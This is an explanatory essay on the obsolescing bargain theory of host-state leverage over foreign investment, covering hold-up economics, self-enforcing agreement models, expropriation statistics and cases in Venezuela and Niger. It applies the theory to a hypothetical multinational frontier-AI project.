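# The obsolescing bargain: host-state leverage over joint investments, from oil and mining to a shared AI project

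## What the obsolescing bargain is

The obsolescing bargain is the theory that when a company invests abroad, the bargaining advantage shifts from the company to the government once the company has built something there. Before building, the company can take its money to another country, so the government offers good terms to attract it. Once the company has spent the money on a mine, a refinery or a pipeline, it cannot leave without heavy loss, and the government can rewrite the terms or take the asset. Raymond Vernon, who taught international affairs at Harvard, set out the theory in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). It became the best-known account of relations between multinational companies and host states, the states on whose territory a venture's main assets lie.

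Suppose several governments jointly fund and oversee a project to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and its main computing sites are in one member's territory. Would the minority partners, who have too few votes to decide anything alone, lose their influence once they had paid, as many foreign owners of mines and oilfields did?

### Vernon's account

Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* presented the main results of a Harvard research project on multinational companies that began in 1965. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, describes the book's wider argument that friction between companies and states is inevitable, because a company pursues profit across many countries and answers to shareholders, while a state pursues many aims within one territory and answers to citizens. The obsolescing bargain took up only about fourteen pages of the book. Eden and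 Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, point out that Vernon had in mind a developing country with natural resources and a foreign company that came to extract them.

Part of the idea predates Vernon. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, trace it to a 1969 lecture by the economist Charles Kindleberger, who treated company and government as a bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer. The government controls access to the deposit but lacks the capital or the know-how to exploit it. The company has both, along with managers and sales channels. The company will refuse any deal that does not cover its cost of capital, and the government will refuse any deal that is worse than leaving the ore in the ground. Between those limits, the outcome depends on bargaining strength, and Kindleberger suggested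 that the host's strength might tend to grow over time. Vernon made the investor's own capital central to the explanation.

At first, the government wants capital and skill, and the company can choose among several countries. The company may not yet know whether the deposit will be profitable, so it asks for a high return to make up for that risk. The government has few other interested companies, so it agrees to terms such as low royalties or a tax holiday, a period of years when the company pays no tax.

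Then the company builds, spending its money on shafts, roads and processing plant. The timing now puts it at a disadvantage, because it has paid at the start and will earn its return over many years. The host gets the capital and jobs early, and dividends flow out later.

Once production is under way, the risk that justified the generous terms is gone, and everybody can see a profitable mine that sends money abroad. Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe this as a fall in the ratio of benefits to costs that the government perceives. The fall is steepest when the venture earns much more than either side expected and remits large profits to the parent company, so an investor's success can reduce its bargaining power.

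Meanwhile, technical knowledge spreads from the foreign venture to local people and firms, some of which may eventually be able to replace it. At that point the government asks for more, perhaps repeatedly. In a 1998 book, quoted by Eden, Vernon summed up the host's attitude after the foreign firm has entered as "What have you done for me lately?"

In this account, the host gains leverage for two separate reasons. The investor is fully exposed once construction ends. The host also becomes able to do without the investor, but more slowly, if at all, because that depends on whether the knowledge spreads. This can happen even if the government signed in good faith. Both sides gain from the venture compared with having no venture, as Eden and colleagues stress, and the dispute is over shares. A minister who inherits a contract, and who sees the profits but never saw the risk, can honestly think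 the old shares unfair.

### One mine, before and after construction

A hypothetical copper mine illustrates the shift. It costs 1,000 million dollars to build and, ignoring interest, earns 2,000 million more than its running costs over its whole life. Building it therefore creates a net gain of 1,000 million for the company and the host state to divide.

Before construction, each side has an outside option, which is the best it can do if it walks away from the deal. The company could develop a deposit in another country and gain 500 million there. The government could license a less capable rival, which would pay it 200 million. The government will therefore not accept less than 200 million for its ore, and the company will not pay more than 500 million, because beyond that point it would do better abroad. Say they settle on 400 million in royalties and taxes, which leaves the company a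 gain of 600 million.

The company then builds the mine. If it left on the day the mine opened, it could sell the trucks and other movable equipment for 200 million. The other 800 million is a sunk cost, money spent on something that the owner cannot move or resell for what it cost. The government could now seize the mine without compensation and have a state company run it. The state company would be less efficient, but it would still earn 1,200 million.

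| Millions of dollars | Before construction | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Company's outside option | 500 (gain from a deposit abroad) | 200 (sale of movable equipment) |
| Host's outside option | 200 (payment from a rival company) | 1,200 (surplus under a state company) |
| Amount to divide | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Host's share that both sides prefer to walking away | 200 to 500 | 1,200 to 1,800 |

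The agreed 400 million lies far outside the new range. If the government now demands 1,500 million, the company keeps 500 million from a mine that cost it 1,000 million. It would have done better not to invest, but it will stay because leaving would bring it only 200 million.

Economists call this a hold-up, in which one party demands better terms from a partner who has already made an investment it cannot withdraw. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) works out the logic for private firms and credits the term "hold-up" to Victor Goldberg's work on government regulation. The paper calls the amount by which an asset's value in its present use exceeds what it would fetch elsewhere the quasi-rent. In the hypothetical mine, the company expected 1,600 million from the finished works under the original deal and could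 get 200 million by leaving, so the quasi-rent is 1,400 million. The government can therefore raise its share by up to that amount, from 400 to 1,800 million, before the company prefers to leave.

Klein and colleagues give the example of a printing press that its owner installs for a newspaper publisher at 5,500 dollars a day. Running the press costs 1,500 dollars a day, and it would be worth 1,000 dollars a day elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is 3,000 dollars. But a second publisher nearby would pay 3,500 dollars, so the first can push the price down by only 2,000 dollars before the owner switches customers. Without the second publisher, the whole 3,000 dollars would be at risk. A mine owner is usually in this worse position. The owner can sell the mine to another company, but the buyer will face the same government and will therefore pay less for it.

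The company becomes dependent on the host government when it invests, because the asset is then worth far more in that place, under that government, than anywhere else. This can happen even if neither side had a monopoly at the outset, such as when ten companies competed for the concession and five countries competed for the company.

A hold-up can also run the other way. The press owner in the example might invent breakdowns just when the publisher has a paper to get out, and ask for more than 5,500 dollars. The mining company could gain similar leverage if only its engineers could run the mine and no other firm would take it on. Seizure would then bring the government nothing, so its outside option would drop from 1,200 million to zero. Any share for the host between zero and 1,800 million would leave both sides better off than a break, and the original 400 million would again fall within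 that range. The company's money would be just as sunk as before, but the company could now withhold something the host needs. Eden and Molot attribute bargaining power to this ability to withhold resources that the other party wants and cannot easily get elsewhere.

A company that foresees the demand for 1,500 million will not build, so nobody gets the net gain of 1,000 million. Even when investors do build, Klein and colleagues expect them to choose less specialized assets than would be efficient, to avoid being locked in. They call the relevance of this to investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious."

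A private firm can ordinarily protect itself against another by buying it or by signing a long-term contract that a court will enforce. A mining company cannot buy a government, and the local courts belong to the state it is bargaining with. Klein and colleagues describe another safeguard, the loss of future business that follows a breach. Thomas and Worrall built a formal model of when that loss is enough to keep a host state from breaking its agreement.

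### From higher royalties to seizure

A host's demands range widely in severity. Many are only for more money, which the government gets by raising the tax on profits or the royalty, a payment on each ton or barrel extracted. Rich countries do this too. Thomas and Worrall note that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, raising it from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982. The companies kept their platforms and licenses but received a smaller share of the proceeds.

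A government may also make demands about how the company operates, such as requiring it to hire and train local staff, buy from local suppliers, transfer technology or keep more of its profits in the country. Each requirement burdens the investor, and some, especially training, also make it easier for the host to do without the investor later.

Some host states go further and demand ownership. The countries of the Andean Pact, a South American trade group, required new foreign firms to sell 51 percent of their shares over fifteen to twenty years. A founder that sells that much becomes a minority partner, still entitled to dividends but open to being outvoted on everything else. Because the Andean rule applied to firms that had not yet invested, they could account for it when deciding whether to invest and how much, whereas a company that faces such a demand after it has built has already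 made those decisions.

At the far end is expropriation, a state's taking of foreign-owned property, with or without payment. It need not come as a decree. Thomas and Worrall, drawing on a 1980 survey by Stephen Kobrin of the Wharton School, list four ways in which governments have forced foreign owners out:

- direct expropriation;
- a forced sale;
- a forced renegotiation of the contract that ends in a transfer of ownership;
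- acts outside the law altogether.

A government can also reach much the same result through a series of taxes, fines, permits and rules, none of which is a seizure by itself. Lawyers call this creeping expropriation.

An investor may care less about whether the host taxes or seizes its project than about how much money it keeps. In the invented mine, the company is equally well off with a tax that leaves it 300 million or a seizure that pays it 300 million in compensation. The host can collect up to 1,800 million by taxing, because the company's engineers stay and the mine runs well, but only 1,200 million, less any compensation, by seizing the mine. A government that cares only about revenue should therefore usually prefer to tax heavily and keep seizure as a threat. An actual seizure suggests that the government wanted control for its own sake, could not collect enough through taxes, or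 believed it could run the operation nearly as well as the owner.

### Why mines, oilfields and utilities seemed most exposed

Vernon's later review article, *Research on transnational corporations*, described raw-material industries as having distant planning horizons, long production cycles and a more or less standardized product. All three increase the risk that the host state will reopen the deal. A mine that needs decades to repay its cost will outlast several governments, any of which may demand new terms. Copper is the same whoever mines it, so a state company can sell it without the former owner's brand. The works are also large and fixed to the deposit, so nearly all of the spending is a sunk cost.

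Eden and colleagues give the usual reasons why factories looked safer: manufacturing investments tend to be smaller and easier to move, the know-how is harder to copy, and a parent company that keeps supplying new technology gives the host a reason to want it to stay. The evidence broadly fits this view. According to Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, support for the obsolescing bargain is strong in the extractive industries and much weaker in manufacturing.

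Infrastructure is more like a mine than a factory. Nobody can move a power station or a water network to a friendlier country, and its customers are local voters who notice every price increase. In his 1998 book, *In the Hurricane's Eye*, Vernon worried about Asian governments that had little experience with foreign investors and were opening large utility projects to them. He thought political risk insurance might be drawing in foreign money too fast and exposing investors to a repeat of what had happened in raw materials.

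## When a host keeps its word without a court to enforce it

Thomas and Worrall worked out when the prospect of losing future investment will make a host state keep a deal that no court can enforce. Economists call such a deal a self-enforcing agreement, because each side keeps it only as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Their model, circulated in 1990 and published in 1994, has one company and one host state that deal with each other every year, with no fixed end.

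### One year in the model

Each year the company decides how much to invest, I, before it knows whether the year will be good or bad. The year's output, r, is then produced on the host's territory. Under the deal, the host takes an agreed payment, t, and leaves the rest to the company. The host can instead keep all of r, but then the company never invests there again. For simplicity, the equipment wears out within the year, so the host can seize only the output.

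Let V be the value, at the start of next year, of everything the host can expect from then on if the deal continues. The host has to wait for that money, so V counts for less today. The discount factor, δ, is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one unit received a year from now. The host keeps its word if

t + δV ≥ r

The left side is what the host is paid this year plus the present value of what it would receive later under the deal. The right side is what the host would get by taking everything now.

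The company will stay only if, at the end of each year, it expects at least to break even on the rest of the deal.

The two conditions are in tension because a bigger investment produces more to share but also raises r, which makes seizure more tempting. The company can offset this with a larger t, now or later, but the increase comes out of its own profit.

### How patient the host must be

In Thomas and Worrall's numerical example, a company that invests I in a year produces 4√I if the year is good and nothing if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Average output is therefore 2√I. The company's best investment is 1, which gives an expected output of 2 and a surplus of 1 a year.

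Suppose the company invests 1 every year, and in a good year the host could seize output worth 4. The company can afford to pay the host at most 2 in each good year, which averages 1 a year and uses up its whole expected profit. Payments averaging 1 a year from next year on are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so the host keeps its word only if 2 + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. A less patient host will seize the output even if the company offers it the entire surplus.

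A more patient host will accept a smaller payment. At δ = 0.9, a payment of t in good years averages t/2 a year, and the whole stream is worth 5t in the year it starts. Future payments start next year, so they are worth 0.9 × 5t today. The condition is then t + 0.9 × 5t ≥ 4, so the host must receive at least about 0.73 in each good year. The host lets the company take the other 3.27 because the payments the host expects to receive in later years are worth that much to it today.

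| Host's discount factor (δ) | Smallest payment per good year | Host's share of the average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 19% |

### Why investment starts small and the host is paid late

The company can do better than this constant deal by postponing the host's payments and adding interest. A host that cares only about the total value of its payments loses nothing by waiting, and the debt gives it a reason to keep its word every year until the company pays. As the payment date approaches, the host's future under the deal becomes more valuable, so the company can safely invest more.

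When the company can set the opening terms, the best contract therefore starts with a small investment and no payment to the host. Thomas and Worrall's formulas give the following path at δ = 0.875.

| Good year | Investment | Output | Payment to host | Today's value of host's future (δV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.26 | 2.03 | 0 | 2.03 |
| Second | 0.43 | 2.61 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Third | 0.70 | 3.36 | 0.25 | 3.11 |
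| Fourth and later | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 3.11 |

In every row, the payment to the host and the value to the host of continuing the deal together just equal the output it could seize. The terms don't change after a bad year, because there is no output to seize.

With the slow start, the company's expected profit over the life of the deal is worth 5.57 today, compared with 4.44 if it invested 1 from the start and paid the host 0.89 in every good year. The host's expected value is 1.81 instead of 3.56, so the host loses more from the slow start than the company gains. With a court to enforce the contract, they could avoid this combined loss.

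Thomas and Worrall call the result a ratchet because the value of the host's future under the deal sometimes rises but never falls. The company can't postpone payment indefinitely, because it would eventually owe so much that it would do better to leave. If δ is at least 2/3, investment climbs to the efficient level of 1. With a less patient host, it levels off lower, at about 0.83 when δ is 0.625, and the host ends up with all the expected profit.

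In the published version, Thomas and Worrall present the company's falling expected return as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Vernon's explanation relied on a large investment that the company could not withdraw, but in their model the equipment lasts only a year. The host's share rises because the host cannot bind itself, and both sides foresee the rise when they sign. A rise in a government's take is therefore weak evidence that it has broken its word. The company pays the host nothing in the early years, which looks like a tax holiday, but in the model the length of this period depends on how soon the good years come.

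Thomas and Worrall also relaxed some of their simplifying assumptions. A poor government that needs steady income receives some payment early, but the general pattern holds unless the government is very averse to risk. If the equipment lasts several years, the host keeps it after a seizure, so its value is added to the right side of the condition. The same would be true of anything else the host could keep using, such as a copy of a trained AI model.

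### Why a known final year destroys the deal

Suppose both sides know that year ten is the last. In year ten the host has no future payments to lose, so it will take everything, and the company will not invest that year. The host then has nothing to lose by seizing the output in year nine, so the company will not invest in year nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the company never invests.

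This argument requires an end date that both sides know. If the project has a 10 percent chance of ending after any given year, another year is always possible, so the host still has future gains to protect. The risk only makes those gains count for less, as if the discount factor δ had dropped from 0.9 to 0.81.

It also requires the company to be sure of what the host will do in the last year. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) models two periods in which some presidents never seize foreign property and others seize it whenever they would gain from doing so. Investors cannot tell them apart at first. A president of the second kind may hold back in the first period to attract more investment in the second, and then seize the new investment. The deal can therefore hold for a while even though both sides know when it will end.

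### How investors make themselves hard to replace

A company can also make seizure less rewarding. Eaton and Gersovitz (1984), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility*, start from the fact that a host can seize machines but cannot stop foreign managers from going home. After a seizure, the host has all the capital but only its own managers, so production falls. Investors bring in capital only until the host would earn as much by seizing it as by keeping the agreement.

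In this model the host loses the managers at once if it seizes the investment, so the threat of losing them works even in a final year. This depends on the host having to decide on seizure before the company sends the managers, which Thomas and Worrall criticized as a "rather forced assumption." If the managers have already done the year's work, the host can take the output before it loses them.

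Requiring foreign firms to train local staff increases the supply of local managers. If capital and managers are most productive together, this makes seizure more attractive, and foreigners respond by investing less. The country still gains from the training, but by less than one would estimate from the new managers' salaries.

Eaton and Gersovitz also found that a host can benefit from facing a heavier penalty for seizure. When many investors compete, the penalty reassures them, so they bring more capital and the host's income rises. An investor with no competitors would instead pay the host less, because with a heavier penalty a smaller payment is enough to prevent seizure.

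Some companies guard against seizure by choosing technology that outsiders would find hard to run, even if it is more expensive. This is one of several defences that Thomas and Worrall collected from earlier studies. Others include winning local allies, placing parts of an activity in different countries and innovating steadily. In the Mexican car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them, and a study of the case suggested that bargaining power might have shifted towards the manufacturers.

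Building in stages keeps some of the investment out of the host's reach. Theodore Moran found that chemical and petrochemical companies departed from the best engineering plan so they would have "something new to offer when host authorities pressed in". Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the federal government introduced a new national energy programme. When the company resumed the project, it planned six separate stages. An executive explained that it wanted to be sure "the incentives are still there" as it went along.

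In *Expropriation and Control Rights*, Schnitzer (1996) examined a different threat, moving production abroad, for a company that must build its plant all at once. Such a company cannot punish the host by withholding later investment, but it can still decide how to use the plant for as long as it owns it.

Suppose a plant earns 100 a year in the host country, or 40 if the company moves part of the work elsewhere. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a host that seizes the earnings gets 100 once and 40 a year after that. A steady tax of 46 a year is worth the same, so the host needs at least 46 to keep its word, which leaves the company at most 54. If the company would earn 30 a year abroad by moving the work, it prefers to stay and pay the tax, and both sides keep the agreement.

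If moving would earn it 58, however, the company would stay only if the tax were 42 or less. The host would then do better to seize the 100. So an investor that can leave too easily may be unable to make a deal, because it cannot credibly promise the host enough future tax. An investor that cannot move anything cannot threaten to leave, so the host can take the full 100 every year.

### When the host can run the project alone

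Thomas and Worrall's basic model assumes that the host cannot operate the project after a break. They remark that a less efficient state operation would add a term to the host's condition without changing the kind of analysis needed. That term can still change the numbers a great deal. In their example at δ = 0.9, if a state company could earn an average surplus of 0.5 a year, half of what the foreign company achieves, the host would have to receive about 1.55 in each good year to keep its word, up from 0.73. If the state company could earn more than about 0.78 a year, constant efficient investment would be impossible even if the host received the whole surplus.

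*Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp 2008) centers on when a host will keep its word without a court to enforce it. In Opp's model, the state can earn some fraction of the foreign company's profit, and investment is possible only if that fraction is below a limit. The limit depends on the host's patience (δ) and on how output responds to investment. It is about 51 percent in one of Opp's numerical examples, where δ is 0.75.

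In Opp's model, a more skilled state company raises the host's income only up to a point. At first, it strengthens the government's bargaining position, and the foreign company pays more. Past that point, the foreign company only breaks even, and it has to invest less to keep seizure unattractive. The host already receives all the profit by then, so its income falls with the investment. The spread of knowledge that Vernon described can therefore shrink the project.

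Opp cites Bolivia, where the new government of Evo Morales announced a takeover of the gas sector. In Opp's account, the government had to abandon the takeover in 2006 for lack of local expertise. Opp also cites an industry study that found productivity gaps of up to 50 percent at national oil companies, with the largest in Venezuela. Yet Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, so a large gap does not guarantee an investor's safety.

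### When investors come back

The threat never to return has a weakness, because carrying it out hurts the company too. After a seizure, both sides could gain from a new agreement, and a host that expects one has less to fear. Thomas and Worrall therefore also studied a milder punishment. The company returns, but on the terms that suit it best, with small investments and late payments as at the beginning. The host's condition becomes

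t + δV ≥ r + δVₘᵢₙ

where Vₘᵢₙ is the value to the host of starting again on those terms.

They worked this out for a simpler case in which output is always √I and the efficient surplus is 1/4 a year. If the company would stay away forever, the deal can reach efficient investment when δ is at least 0.5. If the company would come back, δ must be at least √0.5, or about 0.71. The prospect of return also strengthens the host's bargaining position. Even on the terms most favourable to the company, a very patient host receives the equivalent of about 1/6 a year, or two-thirds of the surplus. Without renegotiation, the host's share could be close to zero. In both cases, investment starts low and rises.

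Other investors may also replace the investment a host loses. Schnitzer reports that Eaton and Gersovitz, in an earlier paper, doubted that an embargo on direct investment would hold, because projects differ so much that a newcomer may not see the seizure of another company as relevant to its own project. Opp similarly concludes that if the host seizes one firm but keeps paying another already in the country, the second has little reason to abandon a profitable business. Common ownership would make seizure riskier for the host, since a conglomerate can withdraw from several industries at once.

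Once a punishment has been imposed, it no longer deters. Thomas and Worrall give the example of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, which nationalised the fuel distribution facilities of three Western oil companies in 1962. The United States cut off aid the next year, as US law required when a government failed to compensate American owners. Ceylon then nationalised nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities. It had already lost the aid, so further seizures put nothing more at risk.

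### When the government may lose office

The models so far treat the host as one decision-maker that lasts forever. A government that may lose the next election has less reason to care about payments due ten years from now. Opp represents this by multiplying the government's discount factor, δ, by its chance of staying in power each year. If δ is 0.9 and that chance is 70 percent, the government acts as if δ were 0.63, which is below the 2/3 needed for constant efficient investment in Thomas and Worrall's example.

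Elections can also restrain a leader, because voters may punish a seizure that deters later investment. In Christensen's model, increasing political competition from a low or middling level raises the risk of seizure. More competition lowers the risk only once voters respond strongly enough to what the leader has done. Christensen found support for this in records of seven mineral industries in 27 developing countries between 1960 and 2002.

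The pattern of late payment may also change if the government values early money more than the company does. Both can then gain if the company pays in advance, in effect lending to the government. Opp finds that this happens when the host starts from a strong bargaining position, and that payment still comes late when the company starts from one. Hungary gave the carmaker Audi a tax holiday until 2011 for a new plant when several countries in the region were competing for such factories. When Volkswagen invested 1.4 billion dollars in the Czech carmaker Škoda in 1991, several manufacturers wanted the deal, and more of the payment came at the start.

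A change of government can also bring investors back. In Opp's model, an impatient government first seizes the industries that the state can run almost as well as their foreign owners, and leaves alone those where the owners' technical lead is greatest. When a more patient government takes over, the industries seized most recently are the first to become safe for private investment again.

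## How often hosts have taken foreign investments, and what became of the partners

Kobrin's 1980 survey found that governments in 76 developing countries forced foreign owners to give up ownership of 1,535 firms between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned stock by book value, the value recorded in company accounts. Over the seventeen years, that averages about a quarter of one percent a year.

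### What the counts include

Two later studies cover a longer period. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, traced seizures from 1929 to 2004, alongside government debt defaults. Hajzler and Rosborough (2016), in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a Bank of Canada working paper, searched news reports and arbitration claims for seizures in developing countries from 1990 to 2014. Both built on Kobrin's definitions, but the three studies use different units to count seizures.

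| Study | Years | What counts as one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobrin | 1960–1976 | A firm forced to divest | 1,535 firms in 76 countries |
| Tomz and Wright | 1929–2004 | A country that seized any foreign investment in a given year | Peak in the 1970s; 46 percent of countries did so at least once |
| Hajzler and Rosborough | 1990–2014 | Forced transfers in one industry of one country in one year | 162 acts in 44 countries |

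If a government takes ten companies in one industry in the same year, Kobrin counts ten firms, while Hajzler and Rosborough count one act. Tomz and Wright count one country, however much it took. These different methods are partly why seizure can look common or rare. Nearly half the countries on Tomz and Wright's list seized something in those 76 years, but over 95 percent of foreign investment by value stayed with its owners in Kobrin's period, which includes much of the peak.

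That share probably makes foreign investors look safer than they were. None of the studies counts ordinary tax increases, the most common way for a host to take more. Investors who expected a seizure also stayed away or invested less, as the models of Klein and colleagues and of Thomas and Worrall predict, so the figures cover only projects that investors judged safe enough to build.

Seizures came in waves. Tomz and Wright found a small surge in the 1960s, a much larger one in the 1970s and another small one around 2004. In between, seizures became so rare that Michael Minor, whose data Tomz and Wright used for 1980 to 1992, titled a 1994 article "The Demise of Expropriation". They later became more common again, with 116 of the 162 acts in Hajzler and Rosborough's data taking place between 2007 and 2014 and only 46 in the seventeen years before that. The number rose until 2010 and then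 fell, never coming near the level of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Venezuela accounts for almost a quarter of the acts, but the rise and fall look much the same without it.

Governments defaulted on their debts mainly in the 1930s and the 1980s, not in the decades when they seized the most foreign property. Tomz and Wright point out that this is odd if one breach ruins a government's reputation with every kind of investor, because a government would then do best to default and seize property at the same time and lose its reputation only once. One possible explanation is that lenders and mine owners care little about how a government treats the other group. Another is that governments took whatever was available, which was direct investment in the 1970s and bank loans in the 1980s. Over the whole period, though, countries that had defaulted were much more likely to have also seized property,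 usually in different years.

The industries at risk are the ones we would expect from Vernon's theory. Natural resources account for 44 percent of the expropriation acts in Hajzler and Rosborough's data, and public utilities for 11 percent. Both figures are higher than the industries' shares of developing countries' economies.

It is harder to tell which countries will seize property. Hajzler and Rosborough compared 44 countries that did with 92 that did not, using scores from a commercial risk-rating firm. On a 12-point scale of risk to investors' contracts, the countries that seized property averaged 5.36 and the others 5.21. On a 6-point scale of corruption, the averages were 3.65 and 3.67. The scores mattered only in combination. Weak protection for investors was associated with more seizures in countries with above-average corruption, but not in the rest.

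Hajzler and Rosborough's explanation adds suspicion of bribery to Vernon's account of why early terms do not last. If voters suspect that a former minister sold generous terms for a bribe, they will want the next government to cancel the deal. In 2013, Guinea's government took back iron mining rights from the company BSGR amid allegations that the country's previous dictator had issued them in return for bribes. An honest investor can suffer from the same suspicion, because the low royalties that compensated it for early risk look like the result of bribery. Hajzler and Rosborough acknowledge that their statistics also fit a different explanation, in which corrupt officials threaten seizure to extort bribes.

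### Oil prices and weak institutions

Oil is a good industry for testing what triggers seizures, because the seizure of an oil company is hard to miss and price records cover the whole period studied. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations worldwide from 1960 to 2006. They summarized an earlier version, with 73 nationalizations up to 2002, on the economics website VoxEU. Most of the 73 were in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs. Nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and resumed when prices recovered.

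Governments tend to seize oil when it is valuable, even though a tax rate that rises with the oil price would give them most of the windfall and keep the more efficient foreign producers in place. But as Guriev and colleagues explain, nobody can hold a government to such a tax.

The condition from Thomas and Worrall's model, t + δV ≥ r, helps to explain why a price spike is dangerous. Suppose that in an ordinary year the host receives a payment of 1 (t), its future under the deal is worth 2 today (δV), and the oil is worth 2.5 (r). The host keeps the deal because doing so is worth 3, more than the oil it could seize. If the oil price then doubles for one year, the oil is worth 5 and the payment, a fixed percentage, rises to 2. The host's future under the deal is still worth 2, because everyone expects the price to fall back. Keeping the deal is now worth only 4, so the host seizes the oil.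 The company could have prevented this by paying 3, but only if it had foreseen the spike and could still cover its costs over the life of the deal.

Guriev and colleagues expected nationalization to be more likely where political institutions were weak. A president who must persuade a parliament and the courts cannot easily trade the country's long-term income for a quick gain. They used two yearly country scores from the Polity IV dataset, one for limits on the chief executive's power and one for democracy. Nationalization was more likely where either score was low, and when the oil price was above its long-term trend.

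Both results held with country fixed effects, which in effect compare each country with itself in other years. The same country was more likely to nationalize oil in years when its institutions were weaker. Lasting differences between countries, such as a colonial past or unusually large fields, could account for both weak institutions and seizures, but they cannot explain this change within a country.

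The evidence on institutions is probably firmer than the evidence on prices. Institutions change at different times in different countries, but the world oil price is the same for everyone, so the price result depends on a few long swings, above all those of the 1970s, when much else also changed. Tomz and Wright note that the great wave of seizures began before commodity prices took off. But Hajzler and Rosborough found that seizures between 1990 and 2014 also broadly followed energy and mineral prices, which makes coincidence less likely.

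### The dispute over factories

Kobrin's 1987 study found little sign that manufacturers lose their bargaining position the way mining companies do. But Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, found that the bargain did obsolesce for American and European manufacturers in India over the fifteen years after the government passed restrictive legislation. American companies kept a smaller share of their original ownership than British and other European ones.

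Vachani distinguished the share a company owns at one time from the proportion of its original share that it keeps. Some factors that earlier researchers had linked to the share owned mattered less for the proportion kept, or worked differently. A company can therefore own a large share when a study measures it and still be losing ownership. Companies gave up some of their shares in exchange for benefits from the Indian government, which Vachani also took into account.

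India's experience only partly supports Vernon, because the erosion followed a change in national law. The factories were already there when the law changed, which must have made the law easier to impose, but this does not show that the companies had become easier to replace.

By the early 2000s, the doubts extended to the whole theory. In *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, Wint and Grosse (2005) cited a United Nations count in which 95 percent of changes to countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made them more welcoming to foreign investors. They asked whether Vernon's cycle had become obsolete, but noted that friction might persist in certain sectors. Within two years of their chapter, seizures were rising again, especially in oil.

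### Venezuela's Orinoco projects, 2007

By 2007, six foreign companies had joined PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, in projects to produce and process the very heavy crude of the Orinoco Belt. They had spent billions of dollars on wells and plants they could not move. That year, with oil prices high, President Hugo Chávez's government ordered the partners to turn the projects into companies in which the state would hold at least 60 percent.

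According to a VoxEU summary by Guriev and colleagues, four of the six companies stayed and gave up control to PDVSA: Total of France, Statoil of Norway, BP of Britain and Chevron of the United States. The other two, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, both American, abandoned their investments in June.

The companies that stayed lost different things. Total's share of the Sincor project fell from 47 percent to about 30, and Statoil's from 15 percent to about 10. Chevron kept its 30 percent of another project, Hamaca, but lost influence over it when PDVSA took over ConocoPhillips's 40 percent. Previously no partner in Hamaca had a majority, so Chevron's votes could decide a dispute between the other two. Afterwards PDVSA had 70 percent and could outvote Chevron on any ordinary decision.

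Companies facing the same demand can choose differently because each must weigh the smaller profit from staying against a legal claim for what it would lose by leaving. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips both left and later won arbitration awards. The choice depends on how much a company expects to collect and how soon, and on what other business it hopes to do in the country. A company with oilfields in many countries may also refuse bad terms in one so that other governments do not ask for the same.

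The split helped Venezuela. If all six companies had left, it would have had to run every project alone. Because four stayed, it gained control of all the projects and kept much of the foreign expertise. As Opp's model would suggest, those four did not leave in solidarity with the other two.

In the same period, Bolivia and Ecuador obtained similar concessions from foreign oil companies, and Russia and Kazakhstan pressed the foreign partners in the Sakhalin-2 and Kashagan fields by citing environmental violations.

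### Niger and the SOMAÏR mine

Niger seized the SOMAÏR uranium mine, in the north of the country, even though the state was the minority partner. Orano, a French nuclear fuel company, held 63.4 percent of SOMAÏR, and Sopamin, which manages Niger's state mining assets, held 36.6 percent.

SOMAÏR, founded in 1968, operated the uranium mine at Arlit, Niger. In May 2023 Orano and the state signed a new partnership agreement. On July 26, soldiers overthrew the president, and relations with France collapsed. West African governments threatened, with French support, to restore the president by force. According to *À qui profitera l'uranium du Niger ?* (2026), an article by the French campaign group Survie, the new rulers then kept the border closed with Benin, whose port of Cotonou had always handled SOMAÏR's uranium exports.

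Orano lost its business in Niger in stages before it lost its shares. In June 2024 the government withdrew its permit for Imouraren, an undeveloped deposit with estimated reserves of about 200,000 tonnes. Africanews' *French nuclear fuel company reports significant losses amid challenges in Niger* (2024) described a government ban on exports from SOMAÏR. Unable to export, the company stopped production at the end of October, according to Amoussou's *Uranium : le Niger accélère les échanges avec la Russie* (2026). In December Orano announced that it had lost operational control. In May 2025 the authorities detained its local representative, Ibrahim Courmo, whose case later went before Niger's Court of Appeal and an international tribunal. On June 19, 2025, the government nationalized SOMAÏR.

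Orano says in its *Annual Activity Report 2025* that Niger took the company's shares outside any legal proceedings and without compensation. It also says it had restarted work at Imouraren, as the government asked, before it lost the permit. Niger's rulers present the seizure as the end of an old injustice. Hessoun (2026), in *Uranium du Niger : Niamey a gagné la bataille politique*, reports their claim that Orano received 86 percent of the revenue from uranium between 1971 and 2024, and Niger 9.2 percent. They have also accused Orano of leaving radioactive waste at an abandoned site. The two sides are in litigation, and no tribunal has yet given a final ruling on these claims.

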